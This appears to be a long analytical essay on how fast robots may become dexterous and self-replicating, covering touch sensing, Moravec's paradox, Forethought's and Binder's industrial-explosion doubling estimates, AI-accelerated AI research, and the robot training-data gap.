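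People have long been able to record sounds and pictures, send them anywhere and play them back, but nobody can do that with what a hand feels. The hand's hairless skin contains about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a volunteer takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, the same volunteer tries with anesthetized fingertips, fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

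Brooks concludes that companies are collecting the wrong data, because video leaves out touch and force, and that they are training robots to learn the wrong thing. Most robot models go straight from current sensor readings to the next movement, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. The first complaint means that the floor in the scaling formula, F, is high for any task that depends on touch, and that more video cannot lower it.

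The historical part of this argument is suggestive, but three successes that needed careful preparation don't prove that a fourth will need it too. The image example is also dated. DINOv2, the network that helped robots pour water in the Tsinghua experiment, is a vision transformer, which learns from data much of what engineers build into a convolutional network. The volunteer with numb fingertips did light the match, though after a lifetime of learning to handle things by feel. One reader told Brooks about a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing demands, and that without touch nobody can reach into a bag and find the right object without looking.

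### Chores without touch

Benjie Holson, who worked with Brooks at the company Robust.AI, criticized the recordings that people make by teleoperation. Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, lists four things they generally lack:

- **Force.** The operator can't feel how hard the robot's wrists are pushing or twisting.
- **Finger control.** Operators struggle to do much more than open and close the hand.
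- **Touch.** Robot hands have far fewer sensors than human skin, and there is no good way to pass their signals to the operator.
- **Precision.** Judging from videos, Holson put it at about one to three centimetres.

A robot can fold towels despite all four gaps, because it can pinch the cloth and see whether it has a good grip. Holson noted some exceptions, including a Generalist AI robot that worked to within a centimetre, and suspected that the remote controls limited precision more than the models did. Holson then set roboticists 15 household challenges, such as spreading peanut butter and turning a key in a lock, that were meant to require the missing abilities.

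Physical Intelligence completed most of the tasks in Holson's test for humanoid robots in under four months, using simple grippers. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%, with less than nine hours of training data for most tasks. The robots had no force sensors, but Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months* that a wrist camera can stand in for them. When a robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the robot can judge the force from that. Holson says he "wildly underestimated" what robots can do with cameras and simple grippers, and he now expects useful home robots to be at least six years away, rather than at least 15.

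This is good evidence that many chores don't need a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence also tried a model that had learned from images and text but had no pretraining on robot data, and it completed none of the tasks. So a shortage of robot data was a bigger obstacle here than a shortage of touch sensors. But the robots were still far less dexterous than people. They failed about half the time and, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. A camera also can't judge force when the point of contact is hidden, as it is at the bottom of a bag.

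Some of the remaining limits are mechanical. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool. But the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, according to The Economist's report in the Hindustan Times. This presumably refers to how the fingers can move, since no robot can yet use its hands as skilfully as a person. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says in the same report that robot hands still can't match human sensitivity. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, and giving a robot that ability would take new sensors and new programming.

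Figure has since moved partway toward Brooks's position. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain in challenge* describes a Figure robot that used touch sensors and cameras in its palms during a four-minute task of 61 actions.

### Moravec's paradox

Holson's challenges are hard for robots even though an eight-year-old could do most of them. This is an example of Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. Sceptics can therefore argue that rapid progress in mathematics and programming is weak evidence of when a robot will be able to make a bed.

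The usual explanation for Moravec's paradox is evolutionary. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is recent, so we don't notice how hard the older skills are. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, published by Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) agrees that a task's difficulty for people is at best a weak guide to its difficulty for AI. But Erdil finds the evolutionary explanation incomplete, because basic communication is also an old skill, and computers exchange information far faster than people do.

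Physical Intelligence treats the paradox as a problem of missing data. Nobody writes instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everybody knows how and few people could put it into words. Language models therefore can't learn this from the web. If this is right, the paradox should fade as companies record more physical work.

Moravec's paradox has a mixed record as a forecasting tool. daily.dev summarizes critics who say that nobody has tested it empirically and that it has encouraged false comfort about progress in robotics. Mobility was Moravec's own example of a skill that is hard for robots, but they have improved at it quickly. Understanding AI reports that a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at a Beijing competition in 2026, while the fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. Handling objects has proved much harder than running, partly because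 an object such as a bag of crisps changes shape when a robot picks it up, whereas "the floor doesn't do anything," as one robotics executive told the newsletter.

### Training for each new item

A robot that has learned one task may still fail at a slightly different one. In May 2026 a writer for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse and drop them into a chute. The robot needed about 40 seconds per item, although Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. Whenever the warehouse stocked a new product, Galbot had to train the robot to pick it up.

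Galbot says the training takes only five minutes per product. A Galbot pharmacy in Beijing stocks 5,000 products, according to AFPBB News' *中国初の医薬品販売エンボディドAIロボット 北京に登場*. Training for all of them would take about 417 hours, and Galbot could then copy the result to other pharmacies. The Beijing robot handles up to 370 orders a day with a reported success rate of at least 99.95%, or at most about one failure every five days at full load. A robot can evidently be useful without generalizing well if somebody arranges its surroundings to suit it.

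Other companies say they no longer need the extra training. PYMNTS's *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (2026) reports that a robot from the German company Sereact picks any product without training at a Swiss logistics firm that moves over 32 million items a year, and that it paid for itself in nine months. So not every company shares Galbot's difficulty, at least in picking, where the object changes but the action stays much the same.

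Robots have more trouble generalizing when the action changes than when only the background does. Pete Florence, Generalist AI's chief executive, told Understanding AI that his company's robots can cope with new backgrounds, but he described a harder case in which a robot has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and then gets one with buckles. According to the newsletter, current robots probably could not manage it. Holson estimates that each step toward generalization takes about ten times as much data, which fits the shallow scaling exponents that Sartor and Thompson found for unfamiliar tasks.

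Spending weeks training a robot for one job makes economic sense if the job is common enough, but Understanding AI argues that conventional machines already do most such jobs. The remaining work varies too much for those machines, and much of it also varies too much for today's AI. New models may quickly widen the range of suitable jobs. Soon after Generalist AI announced GEN-1.5, the startup Skild AI reported that its model could also learn from a single demonstration, on tasks of up to ten minutes.

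According to Understanding AI, longer jobs may also be difficult because planning, which some would leave to a general-purpose model, can't be neatly separated from skills that last a few minutes. People often learn something halfway through a job that changes the plan. For instance, a carpenter who finds that a wall isn't straight will fit the remaining cabinets differently.

### Doubting the method or the date

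When a reader suggested that slow robots could still be useful, Brooks answered that current approaches won't be able to learn the tasks at all, so speed was not the issue. On this view, however much data of the present kind companies collect, progress will flatten out well below human skill until somebody finds a better way to capture touch and learn from it.

In January 2026 Brooks forecast that deployed robots' dexterity would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He allowed that it might improve markedly before then, and he did not predict that robots would never be dexterous. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he says that a new research idea typically takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, after which major improvements can come every six months or so. The curve could therefore stay flat for years and then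 rise steeply.

Other sceptics doubt only how soon capable robots will arrive. According to Understanding AI, the remaining problems will take "many years — maybe even decades" to solve, but companies will eventually make legged robots safe and useful at scale. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in March 2025 that general-purpose humanoids were only a few years away, as Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* reports. Someone who doubts only Huang's date can still accept that robots will improve exponentially, but with a longer doubling time.

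Holson based the original challenges on the belief that robots would need new techniques. Holson has since moved toward doubting the timeline rather than the method, and now names reliability, safety and generalization as the main obstacles. Tasks with hidden contact, such as finding a key at the bottom of a full bag, would help to settle whether that change was right. Brooks is probably wrong about the method if robots without touch sensors keep getting better at these tasks as their training data grows, and probably right if they stop improving until somebody adds touch sensors.

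## The case for a later, slower exponential that speeds itself up

Building factories and repairing machines are slow partly because people do most of the work. If robots could do it, each batch would help make the next. Some forecasters therefore expect robots to lag behind AI software, growing slowly in number at first and then faster and faster. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) sets out this view. It is a self-described rough research note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

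### Desk work first, then factories

Forethought expects AI to automate office work and research before physical work. The tasks that matter for AI research are less varied than physical ones and involve fewer practical complications, and companies already have records of how people do them.

Forethought also expects robots to improve more slowly than AI software once progress starts. It estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology every one to four years. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but even a perfect humanoid would take years to produce in those numbers. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* notes that production would lag even if robots became capable overnight.

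In Forethought's first stage, AI directs human workers. It monitors them through cameras and microphones, advises each one and reorganizes factories. Forethought estimates that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold. This stage needs no robots, so it could come early, but it produces a one-time gain. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that metal and chemical plants already run day and night, so better instructions would not raise their output much. Another, David Manheim, thought the gain could be larger, because the best workers may outperform the average by far more than Forethought assumed.

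In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Forethought imagines the whole system reproducing itself, with many kinds of machine in many factories making parts for one another, rather than a single robot copying itself.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things almost atom by atom and might double in number within days or weeks. Forethought bases this estimate on animals, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. A reader replied that animals grow quickly because they eat material that other organisms have already made, whereas industry has to extract its materials from rock, which takes roughly a hundred times as much energy per kilogram. Forethought answered that duckweed lives on sunlight and still doubles in days. But duckweed gets its carbon from the air, so it doesn't show that metal machines could grow as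 fast.

### How fast robots could make robots

Suppose that one robot, with its share of the factory, takes c robot-years of work to build, and that a share s of all robots does this work. A stock of N robots then adds sN/c robots a year, and doubles every

T = c · ln 2 / s

years. With c = 1 and s = 0.5, that is about 1.4 years. If only a fifth of the robots build other robots, it is 3.5 years. By Forethought's count, the world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently.

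Forethought estimates c in two ways. The first uses US manufacturers' buildings and machines, which are worth about two years of the value the manufacturers add. If they made only buildings and machines, they would reproduce their existing stock in about two years. Forethought thinks good AI management could cut this to a year or less. The second uses a $100,000 humanoid that works day and night at twice an average laborer's productivity. It would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of rapidly building new factories raises that to one to two years, and cheap AI labor brings it back to about one.

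Both figures are payback times, which correspond to c. If new robots start work as soon as they are finished and all of them build more robots, the doubling time is about 30% shorter than the payback time. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Forethought gives an initial doubling time of about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of an appendix.

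Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure with much more detailed data. US government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder used them to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output went into making more machines. It would double about once a year, or every 20 months if half the output went to consumers. The first doubling from today's economy would take several years, because there are few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to build them. A later part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, lets production methods adapt to robot labor and finds a doubling time of four to eight months.

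The agreement between Binder and Forethought is weaker support than it looks, because Forethought credits Binder, among others, with suggesting its factory calculation, and both assume that AI can already do the physical work. Both estimate how fast robots could multiply, not how fast they will become skilful. Brooks could be right that robots will still be clumsy in 2036, and the doubling could start after that. A bigger fleet might make robots more skilful by collecting more training data, but the formula doesn't include this.

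With c fixed, growth is exponential but does not accelerate. Forethought expects c to fall along an experience curve, the tendency of unit cost to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Judging from other industries, it guesses that the stock of robots will double one to five times before c halves. If that takes k doublings, each doubling lasts 2^(−1/k) times as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of one year, this gives:

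| Doublings needed to halve c | Time to grow a thousandfold | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 17 hours |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 6.5 weeks |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 3.4 months |
| c never falls | 10 years | 1 year |

On a logarithmic chart, the first three cases curve upward instead of following a straight line. The top row is impossible for anything like present industry, since nobody can double the world's factories in 17 hours. Forethought acknowledges that growth would slow if costs fell more slowly for one kind of equipment, such as mines or factories, than for the rest.

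One reader thought superintelligent AI would learn more from each robot built, so costs would fall faster. A Forethought author first replied that this would give a single jump, after which costs would fall at the old rate. The author later accepted that AI might keep finding improvements after people had run out of them.

### Wear, people, materials and demand

The formula also leaves out wear. If robots last L years on average, the stock grows at s/c − 1/L. With c = 1 and s = 0.5, robots that last ten years double in number every 1.7 years, and those that last three years every 4.2 years. If they last only two years, every new robot replaces a broken one, so the stock doesn't grow and the feedback can't start.

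A Forethought author pointed out in the replies that the note also implicitly assumes all output goes into growth, whereas today's economy reinvests only about a fifth. At that rate, doubling would take five times as long.

Robots may also be unable to do some of the work. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more people. This argument assumes the freed workers can learn the remaining task, which is plausible for packing boxes but less so for repairing chip-making equipment.

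Chips may be a separate bottleneck. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that even huge spending could expand chip-making quickly, because its lead times are so long. Binder replied that chip-making accounts for a small part of the equipment needed, so companies could compensate by building more plants at once, though he had not studied the industry in detail.

The sharpest exchange was about materials. A reader of Forethought's note argued that cheap robot labor would make land, capital and raw materials expensive, and that mines take too long to open. Finding a deposit and showing that it is worth mining usually takes over a decade. Planning and permits then take 1.8 years, and construction takes 2.6. The author answered that output can still double yearly with a three-year construction time if companies start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the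 one before. The author is right about construction, but someone still has to find the deposits. Cost is probably a lesser problem, since mining makes up only about 1% of output by Binder's figures.

Energy also limits the growth rate. A solar panel takes one to four years to generate as much energy as its manufacture used, so a factory running only on today's panels could not double faster than that. Other readers replied that future panels or fusion power could do better. Binder finds that without fossil fuels, and at today's costs, the economy would take closer to two years than one to double. That growth is still exponential, but the rapid acceleration in the table would also require much better power sources.

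Todd estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that production could reach a billion robots within five years if manufacturers converted car factories. Readers objected that people would still want cars, and that a robot has more motors and joints than a car. Todd replied to the first point that half the factories could still make half a billion robots. Another reader argued that getting materials to factories usually limits production more than the factories themselves do, and converting more car plants would not solve that problem.

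Eventually people may not want more goods. One of Binder's readers asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. After that, growth would depend on new wants or on rivalry between states, such as an arms race.

### AI that does AI research

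Robots can't build robots until AI can control them well, and AI that does AI research could make that happen sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They are members of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*.

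Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%.

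Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appeared a month before that forecast. DeepMind found no significant overall speed-up in its AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. DeepMind's index of model ability, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

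These findings are less contradictory than they sound. DeepMind's index rose about 30% faster, which is roughly the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, although the two measures are different. DeepMind's result is too noisy to rule out a speed-up of that size, and its conclusion is also based on a survey of only 12 senior staff. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that by late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting AI self-improvement for the recent leap in its models. So AI is probably already speeding up some AI research, but nobody has measured the size of the effect well.

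Only part of any speed-up would carry over to robots. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out that an automated researcher can test a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer, but needs real robots to test a better way of training robots. The automated researcher could help by writing more realistic simulations. It could also suggest where to put touch sensors in an artificial skin, but engineers would still have to test whether the material survives a month of hard use. In the earlier example of a 50-week development cycle with 40 weeks of software work, doing the software work 1.7 times as fast cuts the cycle to about 34 weeks.

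A commenter on the article replied that sufficiently intelligent AI wouldn't need new robot-training methods. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, so an AI that surpassed them should be able to do the same. Binder also notes that operators have handled radioactive material with remote arms since the late 1940s. This is a good reason to expect robots to improve suddenly at jobs that a person can already do through one. But even a perfect operator can't use information that the robot's sensors don't collect, such as much of what a human hand would feel. Today's language models are also too slow to control continuous motion.

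### Robots that assemble their siblings

Gajewski forecasts in the Hindustan Times article that a robot will be able to assemble other robots of its own kind by late 2028. That is bold, but it should be easier than matching general human dexterity, because assembly is one repeated job and a company can arrange the workplace to suit the robot. Reliability is the harder part. If assembly took 500 steps and each succeeded 99% of the time independently, the robot would finish without an error in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. At 99.99% per step, it would succeed 95% of the time. A robot that detected and fixed its own mistakes could tolerate a lower success rate per step.

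Even then, assembling a robot from delivered parts is much easier than reproducing the industry that makes the parts. Suppose assembly accounts for a tenth of the work in c, and people do the other nine tenths. If robots made assembly instant and free, the same human workforce could produce only about 11% more robots. To multiply without more human labor, robots would also have to make the motors and gearboxes, produce the metal and build the factories.

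## Whether robot training data can grow fast enough

How soon robots can do that work depends partly on how fast their makers can collect training data. A scaling law produces exponential progress only if the data keeps multiplying, and robot makers started with very little. Developers of language models could use decades of online text, but no similar archive of movement existed. *Physical AI* gives the example of a drawer. A photograph can teach a model what a drawer looks like, but to learn to open one, the model also needs a record of the motor commands, the moment of contact and the motion that followed. Ordinary video doesn't include the motor commands.

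### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates the shortage of robot data in a 2025 Science Robotics editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset that people had recorded by teleoperating robots held about one year of data. Many robots working in parallel had taken most of a year to produce it, so at that rate, a robot dataset as large as the vision-language model's would take about 100,000 years.

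The estimate converts words and images into time at standard rates. Goldberg credits it to a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg describes the same 100,000 years as the time needed to read the text alone. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would read about 12.6 trillion words in that time.

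Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to wait that long, and accepts that learning from data will eventually beat hand-designed methods. But for the next few years, he recommends combining learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. This includes software that calculates the joint angles that put a gripper at a chosen point, and software that plans a path there. Engineers can test, repair and replace each part separately, so a robot can become reliable enough to sell while the parts that learn are still weak. The robot then records data as it works, which its maker uses to teach it related skills.

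Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has done this with parcels. Its sorting machines handled over 100 million parcels in four years and recorded 22 years' worth of robot data, which the company also used to develop a machine that stacks parcels. The sorters still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people then help.

The journal published the editorial alongside *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), which recounts a debate that Goldberg moderated at a conference in Atlanta. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the arguments. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued in favor of data. Rus said that physics provides clean models of controlled settings but not of folding laundry. Her laboratory records volunteers as they cook, including where they look and how hard their fingertips press, some of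 the information that Brooks says video leaves out. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As his team's dataset grew to cover more tasks, robots began to recover from mistakes without being programmed to.

Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned that a system without one may work for a while and then suddenly fail. Billard argued that robotics differs from language because real-world data is scarce and tasks vary endlessly. Animesh Garg wanted to combine models and data. The two camps disagree less than the debate's title suggests, since Goldberg expects data-driven methods to prevail eventually and Tedrake thinks robots will probably need both. They disagree mainly about what to do until there is enough data, so how fast it can be collected matters to both.

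### Remote-controlled robots

Teleoperation produces the data that best matches what a robot needs, because it records the robot's own commands and what happened when the motors carried them out. The equipment has become much cheaper. *Physical AI* puts a complete two-armed system at about $20,000, whereas a single research arm once cost $30,000, according to *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay by a roboticist who used to favor classical planning. The essay attributes much of the recent progress in robot learning to cheap equipment.

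Labor has not become cheaper in the same way, because every hour of data still requires a robot and an operator. For DROID, a widely used public dataset, 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year recording 350 hours. Operators are also slow, because they work with a delay and can barely feel what the robot touches. *Physical AI* cites an experiment in which an hour of teleoperation produced 135 demonstrations, while an hour of people doing the task with their own hands produced about 1,400.

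According to the Hindustan Times article, AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, opened a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in 2024, where operators teleoperate robots in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. The company's public dataset holds 2,976 hours from 100 robots, or about 30 hours per robot. A data factory makes it easier to supervise operators and keep equipment running, but the company has to roughly double its robots and staff to double its output. The recordings also show the same few rooms repeatedly.

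### Recording people

Companies can avoid the cost of a robot by recording people. In one method, people use a handheld gripper that has a camera and the same fingers as the robot. The gripper costs a few hundred dollars, and three people used one to record 1,400 demonstrations in 30 places in 12 person-hours. The recordings don't include the robot's arm, so developers have to check that the arm can reach the same positions. The gripper also doesn't record force unless somebody adds touch sensors. In another method, the operator wears an exoskeleton, a frame over the arms that records the movement of every joint. A two-armed version costs about $600, and in one test its users finished a task in 5.7 seconds on average, compared with 17.3 seconds by teleoperation. But the frame is awkward to wear when recording everyday life.

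Data collected with wearable devices already exceeds Goldberg's figures, though he counted only data from robots. In November 2025, three months after the editorial, Generalist AI announced that robotics was no longer limited by data. It had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of data from people who wore low-cost devices while doing ordinary tasks, and it was adding over 10,000 hours a week. The company had to build the devices and ship thousands of them around the world, so this method costs more to expand than one that needs only a camera.

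First-person video is the cheapest source, because people can record it with camera glasses while they work, and developers can also take it from the web. One public dataset holds about 100,000 hours from 14,228 factory workers, an average of about seven hours each. Dyna Robotics trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours in 2026 and is aiming for 10 million.

Video doesn't record force, and software has to estimate where the hands were in three dimensions. Goldberg considered those estimates too imprecise for robots to learn from, and did not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Special equipment can reduce the problem. For *EgoDex*, an 829-hour dataset, people tied shoelaces and folded laundry while wearing multi-camera Apple headsets that tracked every finger joint.

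In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such video could replace robot data. They pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of first-person video from the web, and an identical model on 5,000 hours of recordings from many kinds of robot. They then post-trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. On new recordings of those tasks, the two models predicted the robot's movements about equally well. On 25 other tasks, the video-trained model's error was about 20% lower. Adding more video kept reducing the error on these unfamiliar tasks, but increasing the robot data from 100 to 5,000 hours made almost no difference.

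The likely reason is that the video was more varied. It showed people doing many different things in homes, workshops and kitchens, while the robot recordings came mostly from laboratories. People also move faster than robots and pause less, so a hundred hours of video contained about 45,000 separate recordings of movements, compared with 8,000 in a hundred hours of robot data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that human movement is better training material than equally varied robot movement, but nobody has that much varied robot data.

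In the team's trials on real robots, the video-trained model succeeded 90% of the time with objects it had never seen, while the comparison model never succeeded. The comparison model had been trained on neither video of hands nor robot data before post-training, so the trials show that pretraining on video helps a great deal, but not whether it works better than robot data on a real job.

Other experiments suggest that robots learn where to put their hands from video better than they learn what to do with their fingers. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. The error in predicting a robot's wrist position fell by 10–20%, but the errors for the fingertips and wrist rotation did not consistently fall. After post-training, success on simulated kitchen tasks rose by only about six percentage points.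 Human hands and robot hands differ most in the fingers, and cameras track fingers less accurately than wrists.

A small amount of robot data can make human recordings much more useful. In the EgoScale experiment, Zheng and colleagues used recordings of people and robots doing the same 344 tasks, about 50 hours of people and four hours of robots, to account for the differences between human and robot bodies. Combining the two kinds of data also helps at a larger scale. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) added 45,900 hours of human data to 14,600 hours of robot data, and average success on 20 real tasks rose from 20% to 30.5% without any training on those tasks.

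### Practice in simulation

Simulation can produce data much faster than people can. NVIDIA generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours for GR00T N1, its model for humanoid robots. At that rate, the same computers would need about 170 years to produce 100,000 years of data, or about one year if there were 170 times as many of them.

An hour of simulated training may not be worth much, because a robot trained in simulation performs worse in the real world, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. Goldberg points out that simulation works well for walking, flying and even backflips. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on friction and on how surfaces deform slightly where they touch. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A simulator may let a peg slide into a hole where a real one would jam, and a robot that learns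 by trial and error can come to rely on such mistakes.

Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, calls a related weakness the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot that has practised a routine many times in simulation can perform it impressively without seeing its surroundings, but it fails when it meets something that wasn't in the simulation, such as a kerb or a small child. Videos of acrobatic robots are therefore little evidence of how they would manage in a crowded kitchen.

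Developers narrow the gap between simulation and reality by adjusting the simulator to match measurements from real robots, and by varying friction, weight and lighting so that the robot doesn't depend on one set of values. Varying the scene can help more than copying it exactly. *Physical AI* describes an experiment in which robots trained in a range of rooms resembling the real one succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 25% for those trained in a single faithful copy.

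Goldberg's pessimism about simulated manipulation now looks too strong. A model with the same design as Physical Intelligence's π0, pretrained only on 630,000 simulated recordings, matched the original, which had learned largely from real robots. In four tasks where the simulation closely resembled the real set-up, it took fewer than eight simulated examples to match the value of one real example. Training in simulation succeeds most often in tasks such as picking things up and putting them down, where the outcome depends mostly on shape and position.

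But simulation may not remove the need for more real data. When researchers trained a robot to push objects, adding simulated data made it two to seven times as successful when they had few real examples. As they added more simulated data, the gains levelled off unless they added real data too. If other tasks follow this pattern, simulation can make each hour of real data more useful, but the amount of real data will still limit how fast robots improve.

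Some developers are replacing hand-written simulators with world models, networks that learn to predict what a robot's cameras would show after a given movement. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes one that learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video. Another group recorded a humanoid doing one pick-and-place task in one room, used a video model to generate footage of it doing other things, and trained it on that footage. The robot learned 22 new behaviors. World models don't need anyone to write down the physics of cloth or soup, but their predictions are less reliable in situations outside their training data. They also tend to predict that actions will succeed, because people rarely record failed demonstrations. As a result, a robot that practises inside a world model may learn to grip objects carelessly.

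### Robots that collect data at work

Robots doing commercial work produce data as a by-product, including records of the failures that demonstrations leave out. William Shi, who runs AgiBot's European operations, expects this to solve the shortage in the long run, because the company will gather more data as it sells more robots. Goldberg's remedy is meant to scale in the same way. A fleet of 10,000 robots recording day and night would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years.

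Ambi's experience gives reason to temper these hopes. Its robots collected 22 years of data in four years, which is about 193,000 hours, or roughly 900 hours a week. People wearing Generalist's devices record over 10,000 hours a week, so they would match Ambi's total in less than five months. Ambi's data is also repetitive, because its machines sort parcels all day and mostly record successful sorts. *Physical AI* suggests that a fleet should send back every failure and human intervention, but only a sample of its routine successes.

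Training also requires knowing which attempts succeeded. This is easy for grasping, since a robot can detect whether it is holding an object, and an early project collected more than 800,000 grasps this way with up to 14 robots. Most other tasks are harder to check and reset, and some researchers have found that a few human demonstrations helped more than many unsupervised attempts. Adding robots also speeds up learning less than proportionally. In another experiment, one robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success on a task, while four robots that pooled their experience took 72 minutes, so quadrupling the fleet made learning only 2.4 times as fast.

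### How long the gap would take to close

Goldberg's 100,000 years are about 877 million hours. GEN-1 was trained on half a million hours, about 1,750 times fewer, so the amount of data would have to double nearly 11 times to reach Goldberg's figure.

| Dataset | Hours | Years of nonstop recording | Doublings still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated dataset, by Goldberg's estimate | 8,800 | 1 | 16.6 |
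| GEN-0, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | 11.7 |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 | 10.8 |
| DYNA-2, 2026 | 1 million | 114 | 9.8 |
| Dyna's aim | 10 million | 1,140 | 6.5 |

At a constant 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need about 1,700 years to reach 877 million hours of training data. If its dataset instead kept doubling every five and a half months, its pace between GEN-0 and GEN-1, it would reach that total in about five years.

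Both calculations fit the same evidence. Collecting 10,000 hours a week for five months adds about 220,000 hours, almost exactly the difference between the two datasets. Growth may well have been faster than linear, because Generalist AI gives the size of GEN-1's dataset only as over half a million hours and described its collection as accelerating. But two data points can't show whether growth is linear or exponential, and the answer is 1,700 years if it is linear and five years if it is exponential.

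The five-year version would require a huge but imaginable amount of labor. During the last doubling, about 450,000 people would have to record for 40 hours a week. At $10 an hour, all 877 million hours would cost about $8.8 billion, which is far beyond a startup's budget but not beyond that of the largest technology companies. Teleoperation would also require a robot for each operator, and 450,000 robots at $20,000 each would add $9 billion.

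Closing the gap might still not produce a dependable robot. Dyna Robotics trained versions of its model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of video, then post-trained them on robot data. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the overall score on 14 tasks rose from 20% to 28%, 45% and 53%. The last tenfold increase added eight percentage points, or about 2.4 per doubling. At that rate, the remaining ten or so doublings would bring the score to about 77%. Individual tasks can improve more suddenly than the average, though. In the same project, a task that involved turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% at a million.

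### What an hour of data is worth

The target of 877 million hours is doubtful because it measures data by reading time. Assuming a faster reader would shrink the gap without adding any robot recordings. Nobody knows how to convert hours of reading into equivalent hours of video, either. An hour of reading covers about 14,000 words, while an hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 images, nearly all of them almost identical to the one before.

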